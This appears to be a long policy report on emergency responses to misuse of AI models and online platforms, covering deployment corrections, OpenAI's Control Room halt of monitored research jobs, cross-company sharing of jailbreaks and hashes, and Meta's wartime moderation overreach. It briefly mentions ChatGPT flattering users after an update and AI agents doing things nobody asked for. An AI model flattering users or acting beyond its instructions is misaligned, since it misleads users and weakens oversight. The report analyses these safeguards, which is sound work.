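*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, September 2023) gathers the options for changing a released model into one toolkit, drawing heavily on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. It groups them into restrictions on users, frequency of use, capabilities and permitted uses, with shutdown as the last resort. The paper focuses on catastrophes, and much of it proposes teams and procedures that companies should set up. Developers have since used many of the same tools against more ordinary misuse.

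Developers routinely block users. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic closed the accounts and built a classifier to look for similar activity. Blocking is precise if the investigation is good, but it reaches only the people staff have found. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the accounts in the espionage campaign it discovered that September. Blocked users can also return, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

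O'Brien and colleagues also recommend an allowlist of customers who keep their access when everyone else loses it. The company must draw up this list before an emergency so that it doesn't have to work out which customers are hospitals during a surge.

**Rate limits** restrict how many requests an account can send in a given time. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit, which lets users build software agents that run nonstop, and some of them use these agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and needs several months to add better protections before it can raise the limit again. Rate limits work well against automated misuse, including the thousands of requests in the espionage campaign, but do very little when a single answer is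 enough to cause harm.

A developer can make an existing classifier stricter in minutes by lowering the score at which it blocks a request, but this also blocks more harmless requests. A new classifier can be more accurate, but the developer has to collect examples, train it and test it on normal traffic. An AI developer is better placed to do this than Facebook was after Christchurch, because it can have a model write extra examples.

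Classifiers also use computing power, which may be scarce during a surge. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its models in research took about 20% as much computing power as the work it was monitoring, though the amount varied a lot. A simple filter on a public service may need much less.

Switching off a feature works best when the misuse depends on it. In October 2025, OpenAI stopped its video app Sora from depicting Martin Luther King after users made disrespectful videos of him and his estate objected. The restriction applied only to depictions of King. X's block on Grok's edits in January 2026 was much broader, but it did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

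A developer can also restrict a risky feature to users who have verified their identity. X's limit to paying subscribers was a weak version of this, since a payment shows that someone has a card but very little about their intentions. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced identity checks for people who wanted fuller use of its models in cybersecurity work. A company that already has such a system can narrow access within minutes during a surge, while building one may take weeks. Criminals can still steal a verified account, however. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' invented cases, a company cuts off even its approved customers for fear that attackers will break into their accounts.

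Rolling back means replacing a model with an earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 to fix a fault rather than to stop misuse. An update had made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions late on a Sunday night, which quickly reduced the problem, and began restoring the old version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours because staff had to keep the service stable. Even a well-prepared company may therefore need a stopgap during a rollback, and the older model helps only if it doesn't have the same weakness.

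Withdrawal takes the model away from everyone. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016 because of its offensive posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022 because it made things up. Hardly anyone depended on either of them yet. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model once other businesses had built products on it, and that a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries. They therefore wanted companies to warn customers in their contracts that access might stop, and customers to have a fallback.

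None of this works on an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from autumn 2026, describes a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system controls research jobs, such as training runs and tests, rather than ChatGPT.

When monitoring software finds a serious problem with a job, it sends the job's identification number to OpenAI's Control Room system. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it does not. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) that a layer that temporarily stores earlier permissions causes a delay in this process. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests until it works again.

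The 35 seconds begin only after a person or software decides to stop the job. In August OpenAI told its research teams to pause a job if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. If they use the full 30 minutes, the halt takes only about 2% of the total time. The 30-minute rule may be the more useful idea for a public service, because the work stops unless someone can show that it is safe to continue.

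A research job is also much easier to stop than a misuse surge. The company owns the job, knows its job number and has no customers waiting for the result. A surge comes from perhaps thousands of accounts, among millions of people doing homework or writing code, and the developer first has to work out which requests belong to it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralised system with its own procedures for emergencies and for taking a model offline. OpenAI may well be able to switch off ChatGPT as fast as a research job, but it would very rarely want to.

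### Comparing the measures

The table applies to models that the developer runs itself. The rollback time comes from OpenAI's experience in 2025, and the other entries are rough judgements.

| Measure | Time to apply | Share of misuse reached | Harm to legitimate users | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block users | Minutes for a known account, days to find a network | Low at first | Low | Easy, if the company reviews appeals |
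| Limit request rates | Minutes with a limit already chosen, otherwise hours | High for automated misuse, low for single requests | Low to medium | Easy |
| Make a classifier stricter | Minutes | Medium | Medium to high | Easy |
| Add a new classifier | Hours to days | High for the misuse it has learned | Low after testing | Easy |
| Switch off a tool or feature | Minutes | Nearly all, if the misuse needs the feature | High for its users | Easy within hours, harder once customers leave |
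| Admit only verified users | Minutes with a system in place, otherwise weeks | Medium to high | High for people without verification | Fairly easy |
| Roll back the model | About a day | High if the new version is the cause, otherwise low | Medium | Slow, since the company has to release the new version again |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes to hours | All misuse on the developer's own service | Very high | Possible, but some customers won't return |

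A company can easily lift an emergency restriction, since restoring a feature takes one command. But restoring it won't help a customer who has already missed a deadline, or recall the fraudulent emails that criminals sent before the company acted.

### An invented surge, hour by hour

Suppose a developer releases a tool that lets its model send emails. Customers use it for 40,000 legitimate tasks an hour. One morning, fraudsters discover that it is good at sending fake invoices, and staff activate the crisis protocol when the fraud reaches 2,000 tasks an hour. They have three measures:

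| Measure | Ready after | Fraud stopped | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the tool off | 15 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| Limit how many emails an account can send | 2 hours | 80% | 5% |
| Add a new classifier for fake invoices | 12 hours | 95% | 0.5% |

Switching off the tool is the fastest measure and the least precise. Staff can do it without knowing anything about the fraudsters, but more precise measures require information that staff mostly lack at the start of a surge. To set a sensible limit, they have to find out how many emails an honest business sends. To build the classifier, they need hundreds of fake invoices and enough real ones to test it on.

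Staff don't have to choose only one. They can switch the tool off after 15 minutes, turn it back on with the sending limit after two hours, and replace the limit with the classifier after 12. If the fraudsters keep trying at the same rate, the first 24 hours turn out like this:

| Response | Fraudulent tasks completed | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 48,000 | 0 |
| Wait for the classifier | 25,200 | 2,400 |
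| Keep the tool off all day | 500 | 950,000 |
| Use all three in sequence | 5,700 | 92,400 |

The sequence stops 88% of the fraud and blocks less than a tenth as many legitimate tasks as disabling the tool for a full day would. Most of the blocked tasks (70,000) fall in the first two hours.

Switching off the tool becomes harder to justify as better measures arrive. Before the limit is ready, the shutdown blocks 20 legitimate tasks for each fraudulent one it prevents. Once the limit is ready, keeping the tool off instead of using the limit would block 95 more legitimate tasks for each additional fraud prevented. After the classifier is ready, the number rises to 398. If staff think a fraud is about 50 times as bad as a blocked email, they should switch the tool off at once and turn it back on after two hours.

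Real fraudsters would adapt, some by spreading their work over more accounts so that the limit affected them less. Staff would therefore have to keep measuring how much fraud each step still stopped. Reviewers would also be closing accounts throughout the day, which would have a greater effect later, once they had found more of them.

The company could have avoided the shutdown by spending an afternoon choosing a sending limit before it released the tool. If the limit had taken effect after 15 minutes and the classifier after 12 hours, fraudsters would have completed 6,400 tasks and the company would have blocked 25,900 legitimate ones. That is 700 more fraudulent tasks completed than under the full sequence, but 66,500 fewer legitimate tasks blocked.

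## Coordination between companies and with governments

If one developer stops fraudsters from generating fake invoices, they can open accounts with a competitor the same day. The competitor then has to find out for itself what the first company already knows. Platforms have a similar problem when an attacker's video can be uploaded to dozens of sites at once.

When GIFCT activates its protocol, it alerts member companies and gives them context, such as what has happened and which material comes from the attacker. Members can then exchange hashes of that material. GIFCT also notifies the government of the country where the attack took place. Each member decides what to do with the copies it finds, and GIFCT doesn't remove anything itself.

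### The Buffalo attack

On 14 May 2022 an 18-year-old far-right extremist killed ten people and wounded three at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York. He had copied large parts of his manifesto from the Christchurch attacker's, and like him he broadcast the attack live. He used Twitch, a video site popular with gamers. Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a review of how companies responded, found that Twitch stopped the broadcast within two minutes of the first shots and that at most 28 people had watched any of it.

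Twitch was much faster than Facebook had been in 2019, but someone, probably a viewer, recorded the broadcast, and millions of people eventually saw the footage. Twitch could do little once copies were on other companies' services.

GIFCT activated its Content Incident Protocol at 4:52 p.m. local time, about two hours after the attack. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022), a debrief from that June, says that staff and member companies were already exchanging information by then. But members could add hashes of the attacker's material to the shared database only after activation. GIFCT could activate the protocol only if the material had appeared on a member's service or was so widely available that it inevitably would, so some copies would already be circulating before anyone could share a hash.

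GIFCT alerted all its members, the US government and its own advisory committee. Members searched their services and judged what they found under their own rules. During the activation, which lasted just under 26 hours, members added hashes for about 870 visually distinct items (740 images and 130 videos).

Four days before the attack, GIFCT had rehearsed an activation of the same protocol in an exercise with members and outside experts (GIFCT, 2022).

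### How companies share hashes

1. A member finds a copy of the video, and reviewers confirm that it comes from the attacker.
2. Software turns the file into a hash. The hash contains no information about the user who posted the file, and nobody can easily rebuild the video from it.
3. The member adds the hash to GIFCT's database.
4. Other members compare it with the hashes of files on their own services and of new uploads.
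5. When two hashes match, the company removes the file, sends it to a reviewer or leaves it up, depending on its rules.
6. If reviewers find an altered copy that did not match, they hash that version too.

The last step can go on for days because any change to a file completely changes its exact hash. Someone who saves the video at slightly lower quality makes a copy that looks the same to a viewer but no longer matches.

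Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which describe roughly what a picture looks like. In a simple version, software shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the rest. It compares two pictures by counting the digits that differ. A lower-quality copy might differ in two or three digits, and a copy with a thick border and a caption in 15. A mirror image might differ in about 30, almost as many as the 32 we would expect on average from two unrelated pictures.

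The company has to choose how many differences to tolerate. Suppose 10 million pictures arrive in a day, the database contains 870 hashes, and the hash digits of unrelated pictures are as random as coin tosses. If the company accepts up to ten differences, it will get about 87 false matches and miss the copy with the border. If it accepts up to 16, it will catch that copy but get about 336,000 false matches. Real systems use longer hashes and real pictures aren't random, so the numbers will differ, but every company faces the same trade-off.

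Keeping the matching tolerance fairly strict and adding a new hash for each altered version usually works better. GIFCT counts files that look nearly identical as one item, so the 870 items were versions that a person could tell apart. Many people must have edited the material, often to evade detection. The count does not measure how many people saw it.

### Copies outside the system

Hashing did not help when posts linked to copies of the video on other sites. Facebook told Ofcom that such links made up most of what spread on Facebook and Instagram. Many of the sites hosting the copies were small file-sharing services outside GIFCT, with no access to its database. Ofcom names the video host Streamable among the sites where the footage spread, but it doesn't say how many of the millions of viewers watched on each site.

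GIFCT had planned to let members share hashes of web addresses and PDF manifestos, but neither feature was ready in May. Even a shared list of addresses would have had limits, because anyone can upload the video again at a new address. Removal by the host is more effective because it breaks every link to that copy.

Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-supported organisation, keeps a database of web addresses with terrorist content and alerts the sites that host it, whether or not they belong to any coordination scheme. By 19 May it had found 105 copies of the video and manifesto on 26 platforms, but this was five days after the attack, and each site still had to decide whether to act.

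GIFCT had 19 members at the time. To join, a company must ban terrorist activity, be able to review reports and appeals, regularly publish data about its moderation and commit to human rights. These are reasonable conditions for access to a powerful shared database, but they exclude many of the sites people turn to when the big platforms remove a video. A file host with two employees may be unable to meet them, and other sites may not want to.

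The effect of the shared response is hard to measure. Some experts Ofcom interviewed thought the database and protocol had significantly reduced the spread of terrorist material on members' services since Christchurch. But Ofcom compared Buffalo with a series of shootings in Memphis that September, which the gunman partly broadcast on Facebook. GIFCT activated its protocol both times, and the Buffalo footage spread much further. Ofcom concluded that the industry's response had "very little role in determining spread" and that a small group of committed supporters mattered more.

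The comparison doesn't support the first half of that conclusion. GIFCT activated its protocol after both attacks, so the difference between them doesn't show what the protocol changed. Without the protocol, the Buffalo video might have reached twice as many people, or about the same number. To find out, researchers would need to know how many uploads each member blocked because of another member's hash.

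### European and Christchurch Call protocols

The government of any member state can activate the European Union's Crisis Protocol itself, and so can Europol. The protocol was agreed in 2019 through the EU Internet Forum, which brings together governments, European agencies and online companies. By October 2022 it had been activated once, after a terrorist murdered the French teacher Samuel Paty in 2020 and related material spread online. The forum included some companies that GIFCT did not, such as TikTok.

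The Christchurch Call's protocol is broader. It defines a crisis, what governments and companies should each do, and how they should communicate. Ofcom doesn't say who may activate the protocol and doesn't record any activation, even for the Buffalo attack. But the New Zealand government's Christchurch Call Unit did hold a debrief on the attack with governments, companies and civil society groups.

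Australia, New Zealand and Britain also have national protocols, according to GIFCT's *Handbook on Measuring and Evaluating Incident Response Online* (2023). Several of these groups could therefore contact a company about the same video. GIFCT has run and joined exercises to work out how its protocol fits with the EU's and the Christchurch Call's. The handbook recommends that during an incident and for the next 24 hours, response teams contact only the people who need to act or share information. The public can get a fuller account later.

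It isn't always obvious which governments need to know about an attack. GIFCT notified the United States about the Buffalo attack because it happened there. But people also sent the video of it, with hateful messages, to survivors of the Christchurch attack, and the New Zealand government had to warn the affected communities and offer them support. Australia's online safety regulator sent removal notices to hosts around the world. A company can delete a file from its own service, but it seldom has a way to reach survivors in another country or the authority to order another business to remove something.

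### The Frontier Model Forum

The closest counterpart to GIFCT among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined, which makes six members. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the dangers of the most advanced models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

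- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who may be behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks.

The agreement also limits how a company may use the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes nine permitted uses, all for safety and security. For example, a company may improve its safeguards, test its models, train them to close known gaps or look for misuse on its own service. These limits make it easier to tell a competitor about a flaw, because the competitor might otherwise use the information in its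 marketing or to copy a product.

In the agreement's first year, members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures. They also used it to develop guidance and test data for requests about biology and cybersecurity that could have a harmless or a dangerous purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that this work has supported members' efforts to make their models safer, but doesn't say how many items they shared or how quickly. The forum planned to try sharing with other AI developers next.

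Much ordinary misuse probably falls outside the agreement. Fake invoices, for example, do not involve weapons of mass destruction or advanced cyberattacks. If the fraudsters had used a jailbreak, the developer could share it as a vulnerability, but it is less clear whether the developer could share what it knew about the fraudsters. Grok's sexualised images would have fit the agreement even less well because Grok made them on request, without a jailbreak. xAI is also not a member of the forum.

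A narrow agreement lets each company assign specialists who understand the danger, without flooding them with reports of every scam. The members also had to settle difficult legal questions before they could share anything, which would have taken longer for a wider range of harms. But users who lose access to these six companies' models can turn to a developer outside the forum or to a business that hosts open-weight models. The small file hosts exposed much the same weakness after Buffalo.

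### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that it thinks people often confuse:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time | After an incident, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who | Companies, researchers and governments exchange information | Usually a company informs an authority | The affected developer leads |
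| Why | To learn and prevent harm | To give authorities oversight | To contain and repair the damage |

The distinction between sharing and reporting is useful because a company may keep quiet about a near miss if telling its competitors would also create a legal duty to report it to a regulator. The forum therefore wants governments to keep the two separate. It also wants them to allow enough time for analysis before a report is due, which is reasonable for a full explanation of what went wrong, but not for a short early warning like the one in the EU's NIS2 directive.

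A GIFCT activation doesn't fit neatly in any of the columns. The companies share information, but in response to a particular event and to contain harm that is still spreading. The forum describes sharing as something that generally happens before a defined event, and incident response as mainly the affected company's job. It mentions lawyers, technical consultants, security contractors and government agencies as possible outside help, but not other AI developers.

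The agreement probably allows a joint response to a danger within its scope. Members may use shared information to detect misuse and strengthen their safeguards, and the published terms don't require them to wait until the incident is over. However, the terms don't include a way to declare a joint emergency or a deadline for members to answer a warning. The use of shared information that the forum labels "incident response" covers only plans that companies make in advance.

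In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told a US congressional subcommittee that many developers already had voluntary channels to the federal government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He wanted officials to improve these channels rather than create new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell each other under competition law, and on when the government might have to publish information that companies provide voluntarily.

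### What could serve as an AI hash?

Developers facing a misuse surge often have no single original file to hash, so they would need to share something other than hashes. The ratings in the table are rough judgements, and "competition risk" means the risk of breaking competition law.

| Signal | Accuracy | Privacy risk | Competition risk | Danger if leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack pattern | Medium, lower once users change it | Low without users' own text | Low | High |
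| Account identifier | High for a match, but easy to replace | High | High | High |
| Payment indicator | Medium to high, except for stolen cards | High | Medium to high | High |
| Network indicator | Low by itself | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Hash of an image | High for close copies | Low to medium | Low | Low |

**An attack pattern** describes how people misuse a model, such as the structure of a jailbreak or a way of splitting a cyberattack into harmless-looking steps. An exact hash of a jailbreak is nearly useless, so developers would have to share a description of the method or a classifier that recognises it. The pattern may work on one company's model and fail on another's. The greatest danger is a leak, since a good description of a jailbreak is also a set of instructions for using it. Sharing the classifier may therefore be safer than sharing the prompts, although a determined attacker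 could learn something from the classifier too.

Companies could share account identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, as hashes, but this would protect privacy only weakly. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that tests a billion a second could hash them all in ten seconds to find a match. A video has far too many possible versions to guess this way. Companies can use cryptographic methods that reveal only the identifiers their lists have in common. But a fraudster can still get a new email address in a minute, and an innocent person whose account was stolen may lose access to several services at once.

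Competition law is also a greater concern here. It can forbid competitors from agreeing not to serve a certain customer, and developers that automatically banned everyone on a shared list might be accused of doing that. GIFCT's model, in which members share evidence and decide separately, is much safer.

A payment indicator, such as a code derived from a bank card number, is harder to replace than an email address and can link many accounts that look unrelated. But a stolen card identifies its owner rather than the thief, and companies would be sharing financial information about each other's customers. Perhaps a payment company could do the matching and tell each developer only about its own accounts.

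**A network indicator** might be the internet address the requests come from, or the address of a server an attacker uses to control malware. Security companies already exchange these indicators routinely. But an internet address is weak evidence against a person, because thousands of students at a university may share one. Attackers can also change their addresses within minutes, and EU law may protect an address as personal data.

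Hashes are useful when the misuse involves a file, such as an image. A developer can hash a sexualised picture that its model has made and give the hash to platforms, which can then block copies. With the victim's consent, it could also hash the original photo and share that hash with other developers, who could then recognise the photo and refuse to edit it. This would help because people who want to make sexualised pictures of the same classmate often start from the same yearbook photo. But the victim has to know about the abuse first, and the hash won't match a different photo of her.

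As with the alarms for declaring a crisis, two weak indicators are more reliable together. Suppose 50 of a developer's million users are running a scam. An attack pattern from another company matches 45 of them and about 1,000 other users, so only 4% of its matches are correct. A list of internet addresses matches 40 of the 50 and about 5,000 other users, so fewer than 1% are correct. If the two indicators' errors are independent, both will match 36 scammers and only about five innocent people, so 88% of the joint matches will be correct. That is accurate enough to send those accounts to a reviewer, but not to ban them automatically. The two companies wouldn't need to exchange names, email addresses or card numbers.

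Companies will sometimes make the same mistake, for example by flagging an internet address that security researchers at one university share while testing the new jailbreak. Each indicator should therefore come with the reason for suspicion, when the company last saw it and an expiry date.

### Joint action in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has publicly documented a case from 2025 or 2026 in which AI developers responded together to a surge in misuse while it was happening. Some may have done so in private, since the forum's channel is confidential. Before the 2025 agreement, the forum had already helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's misuse reports. These warnings were useful, but they concerned findings that the companies were making public.

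The nearest case concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect distillation attempts that breach their terms of service. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the matter. If they are right, competitors can exchange operational details about people who are misusing their models, and the legal obstacles can be overcome.

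But the companies have an unusually strong reason to cooperate on distillation, because a successful copy can take their customers. They also have a safety reason. Meserole told Congress that a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. Distillation is persistent, so companies can spend weeks investigating it. A wave of fraud or sexual deepfakes leaves less time and mostly harms people outside the company.

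Other joint efforts in 2026 had less to do with responding to a crisis in progress. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, published an open letter about the danger of AI cyberattacks. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the letter called on governments and technology companies to act now.

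The same month, a group of more than 120 organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how companies would confidentially report security incidents and near misses, and the exchange would notify the organisations affected. It could also publish detection rules. The proposal covers both open and proprietary models, so it might eventually reach hosting companies that the forum does not.

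SAFE's supporters worry mostly about AI agents that do something nobody asked for. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that such failures often have "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". Misuse by people is somewhat easier to detect and block, because a fraudster still needs accounts, a way to pay and an internet connection, and will probably reuse a method that works.

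GIFCT publicly announced the Buffalo activation 72 minutes after it began, and three days later it published the number of items that members had hashed. The Frontier Model Forum could publish similar figures without revealing any jailbreaks. These could include how many urgent warnings its members sent in a year, how many hours other members took to act, and how often those members found the same misuse on their own services.

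## Overreach: when emergency action goes too far

Overreach is emergency action that is broader, longer or less accurate than the danger justifies. For example, a warning shared between companies to stop a fraudster can lead several of them to block an innocent customer. Staff may find overreach hard to recognise during a crisis because abusers also complain about restrictions, often in the same words as legitimate users.

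### A test for emergency restrictions

The Oversight Board judges Meta's decisions by a test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The treaty binds governments rather than companies, but Meta has promised to respect human rights, and the board uses the test to interpret that promise. As the Oversight Board explains it, a restriction on expression has to meet three requirements:

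- **Legality:** people can find the rule and understand what it forbids, and it does not give the staff who enforce it unlimited discretion.
- **Legitimate aim:** the restriction protects something like public order or the rights of other people.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** the restriction can achieve its aim, no less intrusive measure would do so, and its costs are in proportion to the interest it protects.

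Almost any emergency measure has a legitimate aim, so most disputes are about the other two requirements. The test can also support intervention. After Meta responded too slowly to the UK riots, the board used the test to conclude that the company should have removed all three posts.

A measure is too broad if it restricts harmless activity even when it works as intended. For example, switching off an email tool to stop fake invoices also cuts off every honest business that uses it. A measure is too inaccurate if it is meant to spare those businesses but blocks some of them as suspected fraudsters. It lasts too long if it continues after the danger has passed. A company needs to know which problem it has, because a better classifier won't fix a rule that is too broad.

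### Meta's filters after 7 October 2023

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing an estimated 1,200 people and taking about 240 hostages. Israel's military response had killed more than 18,000 people in Gaza by mid-December, according to the health ministry there. Hateful comments surged on Instagram after Hamas's attack, and Meta's managers tightened the automatic filters, according to *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Newley Purnell, Sam Schechner and Jeff Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2023).

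Instagram normally acted against a comment only if its classifier was at least 80% confident that the comment was hostile. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises the Journal's report, Meta lowered this threshold to 40%. The change worked well enough in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but hostile comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories. Meta then lowered the threshold to 25%, but only there.

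If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, a comment with a score of 30% would have a 70% chance of being harmless, and between 60% and 75% of the comments that Instagram hid only because of the second cut would have been harmless. The real share may have been higher. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) reports that an audit commissioned by Meta found its Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects.

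Besides the comment in its headline, The Intercept saw two hidden comments that contained only hashtags such as #ceasefirenow. Readers could still open hidden comments with a click, so hiding them was milder than removal. A Meta spokesman said the company had no special rule about the flag and hid it only in "offensive" contexts, such as comments that celebrated someone's death.

Meta told the Journal that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke its rules, so it needed a lower threshold there to get the same result as elsewhere. This is a coherent idea of fairness, because it aims to show readers in each place a similar amount of abuse. But it also meant that Meta acted on weaker evidence there, so a harmless comment from Ramallah was more likely to disappear than an equally harmless one from Beirut. Meanwhile, Meta wasn't using its Hebrew classifier for hostile speech on Instagram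 comments at all, because it had too little data for the classifier to work properly.

### Two videos from the war

In December 2023 the Oversight Board used its fast procedure for the first time and decided two cases in 12 days. The board confirmed that Meta had lowered its thresholds for removing posts from Israel and Gaza, in every language, under its rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The board did not publish the new thresholds.

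The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* concerns an Instagram video, posted in November, that showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza City. Meta's software removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal. When the board chose the case, Meta reviewed the video again and couldn't tell whether it showed internal organs, which its rules prohibited. Meta decided it should have left the video up with a warning screen either way, because the user had posted it to raise awareness.

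The board blamed the lack of human review and thought the lower threshold might have made matters worse. The evidence for the second point is weak. Meta's software rejected the appeal because it had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules, so without human review, the video might have been removed even at the usual threshold.

When Meta's software removed copies of videos that specialist staff had already judged to break the rules, the company sensibly withheld the "strikes" that can lead to a suspended account. This made people who lost a post by mistake less likely to lose their account too. The board welcomed this but said it did not protect people's ability to share important information about the war. It also objected that Meta still kept the restored video out of recommendations to adults. In *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023), Meta acknowledged the disagreement and said it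 would take no further action.

The board accepted that a crisis can require exceptional temporary measures. In October, Meta was dealing with terrorists who broadcast killings they committed, but by November many graphic posts came from civilians showing what had happened to them. On 11 December, nine weeks after the attack, Meta had still not restored its old thresholds.

The other case was about a video of an Israeli woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta at first removed all such footage to protect the hostages' safety and dignity, and the board agreed with that. Around 20 October, Meta began to allow it when people shared it to condemn the kidnappings or call for the hostages' release, but only from accounts on its "cross-check" lists, which give selected users extra protection against mistaken removals. Meta didn't extend the exception to everyone else until 16 November,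 so for almost four weeks it could remove a post by a hostage's cousin while allowing the same post from a celebrity on the lists. The arrangement treated users unequally, and it also fell short on legality because the criteria for getting on the lists were not transparent.

### Counting wrongful restrictions

The campaign group Human Rights Watch asked people to send it examples of online censorship about Israel or Palestine, whatever their viewpoint. It published the request in English, Arabic and Hebrew and reviewed 1,285 reports by 28 November. It excluded cases with too little evidence and posts that might incite violence, which left 1,050. Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) describes 1,049 of these as peaceful support for Palestine and one as support for Israel. In more than 300 cases, people could not appeal because the appeal mechanism didn't work.

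Human Rights Watch's cases show that Meta restricted many peaceful posts, in similar ways, and often without a working appeal. But the ratio of 1,049 to one doesn't measure Meta's bias, because people who answer a human rights group's request aren't a random sample of Instagram users. Human Rights Watch itself says its cases don't necessarily reflect the overall distribution, and CTech, an Israeli technology news site, criticised how the group collected and analysed them. The total doesn't give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many posts Meta judged correctly.

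The cases also came from more than 60 countries, and most were in English. Meta had lowered its removal thresholds only for posts from Israel and Gaza, so that measure cannot explain most of the cases. Meta had separately made its software more cautious about what it recommended across both services. Some posts probably fell under its permanent ban on praising organisations such as Hamas. Governments also requested removals. Israeli prosecutors sent platforms 9,500 requests in about the first five weeks, nearly 60% of them to Meta, and the platforms reportedly complied with 94%. Many of these mistakes would therefore have continued even if Meta had reversed its emergency measures.

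The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh received more than 1,400 complaints of unjustified moderation in the period after 7 October, compared with 1,100 in all of 2022, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. But people post more during a war, so some of this increase would have happened even if Meta's error rate had stayed the same.

Meta told Human Rights Watch that its temporary measures could end up "inadvertently limiting harmless or even helpful content". It was less conciliatory in public, saying that the report "ignores the realities" of enforcing rules worldwide during a fast-moving conflict, according to Scripps News. Meta was right that it had to act quickly, but it could have had people recheck a random sample of the removals and published the error rate.

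Appeals are a poor substitute for such a sample. In the first three months of 2020, Facebook removed 6.3 million pieces of what it considered terrorist propaganda, according to Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable*. Users appealed 180,100 removals, and Facebook restored 22,900 items after those appeals. It restored another 199,200 that nobody had appealed. Counting only successful appeals would have missed about 90% of the mistakes Facebook corrected.

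### Lost evidence of war crimes

Some wrongly removed videos can't be replaced. Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 items on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that its reports had cited since 2007, and found that 619, or 11%, were gone. But it could only check material that somebody had seen and cited. YouTube removed about six million videos in early 2020, roughly half of them before any user had watched them, and nobody outside the company can say what the unwatched videos showed.

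In 2023 the BBC tried to upload four videos of civilians killed in Ukraine to Instagram and YouTube. The platforms deleted three within a minute and all four within ten, according to the Kyiv Post. Prosecutors may need such footage years later, and international investigators usually can't compel a company to hand it over.

Exceptions for newsworthy material have not solved the problem. The Oversight Board's *Sudan graphic video* reports that Meta made 17 such exceptions to its rules on graphic violence in a year. Meta had removed 90.7 million items under the same rules in nine months of 2021. Most of those removals were probably justified, but it is hard to believe that only 17 deserved an exception. One of the 17 was a video of a badly wounded civilian after Sudan's military coup. Within three days, Meta decided to restore it, but took nearly five weeks to do so because of an internal misunderstanding.

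A company can remove a video from public view and still keep a sealed copy. Meta told the board that it keeps removed content for a year, and the board wanted it to keep possible evidence of atrocities for longer. American companies already have to preserve child sexual abuse material for a year and send it to a national centre that can hold it indefinitely.

### A stabbing video in Sydney

A restriction can also cover too many countries. On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon in a Sydney church, and an 11-second video of the attack spread online. The next day Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts. Other large companies had taken the video down at the regulator's request, according to the BBC's *X refused to take down video viewed by Southport killer*. X blocked the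 posts only in Australia, where people could get around the block by using a virtual private network to appear to be in another country.

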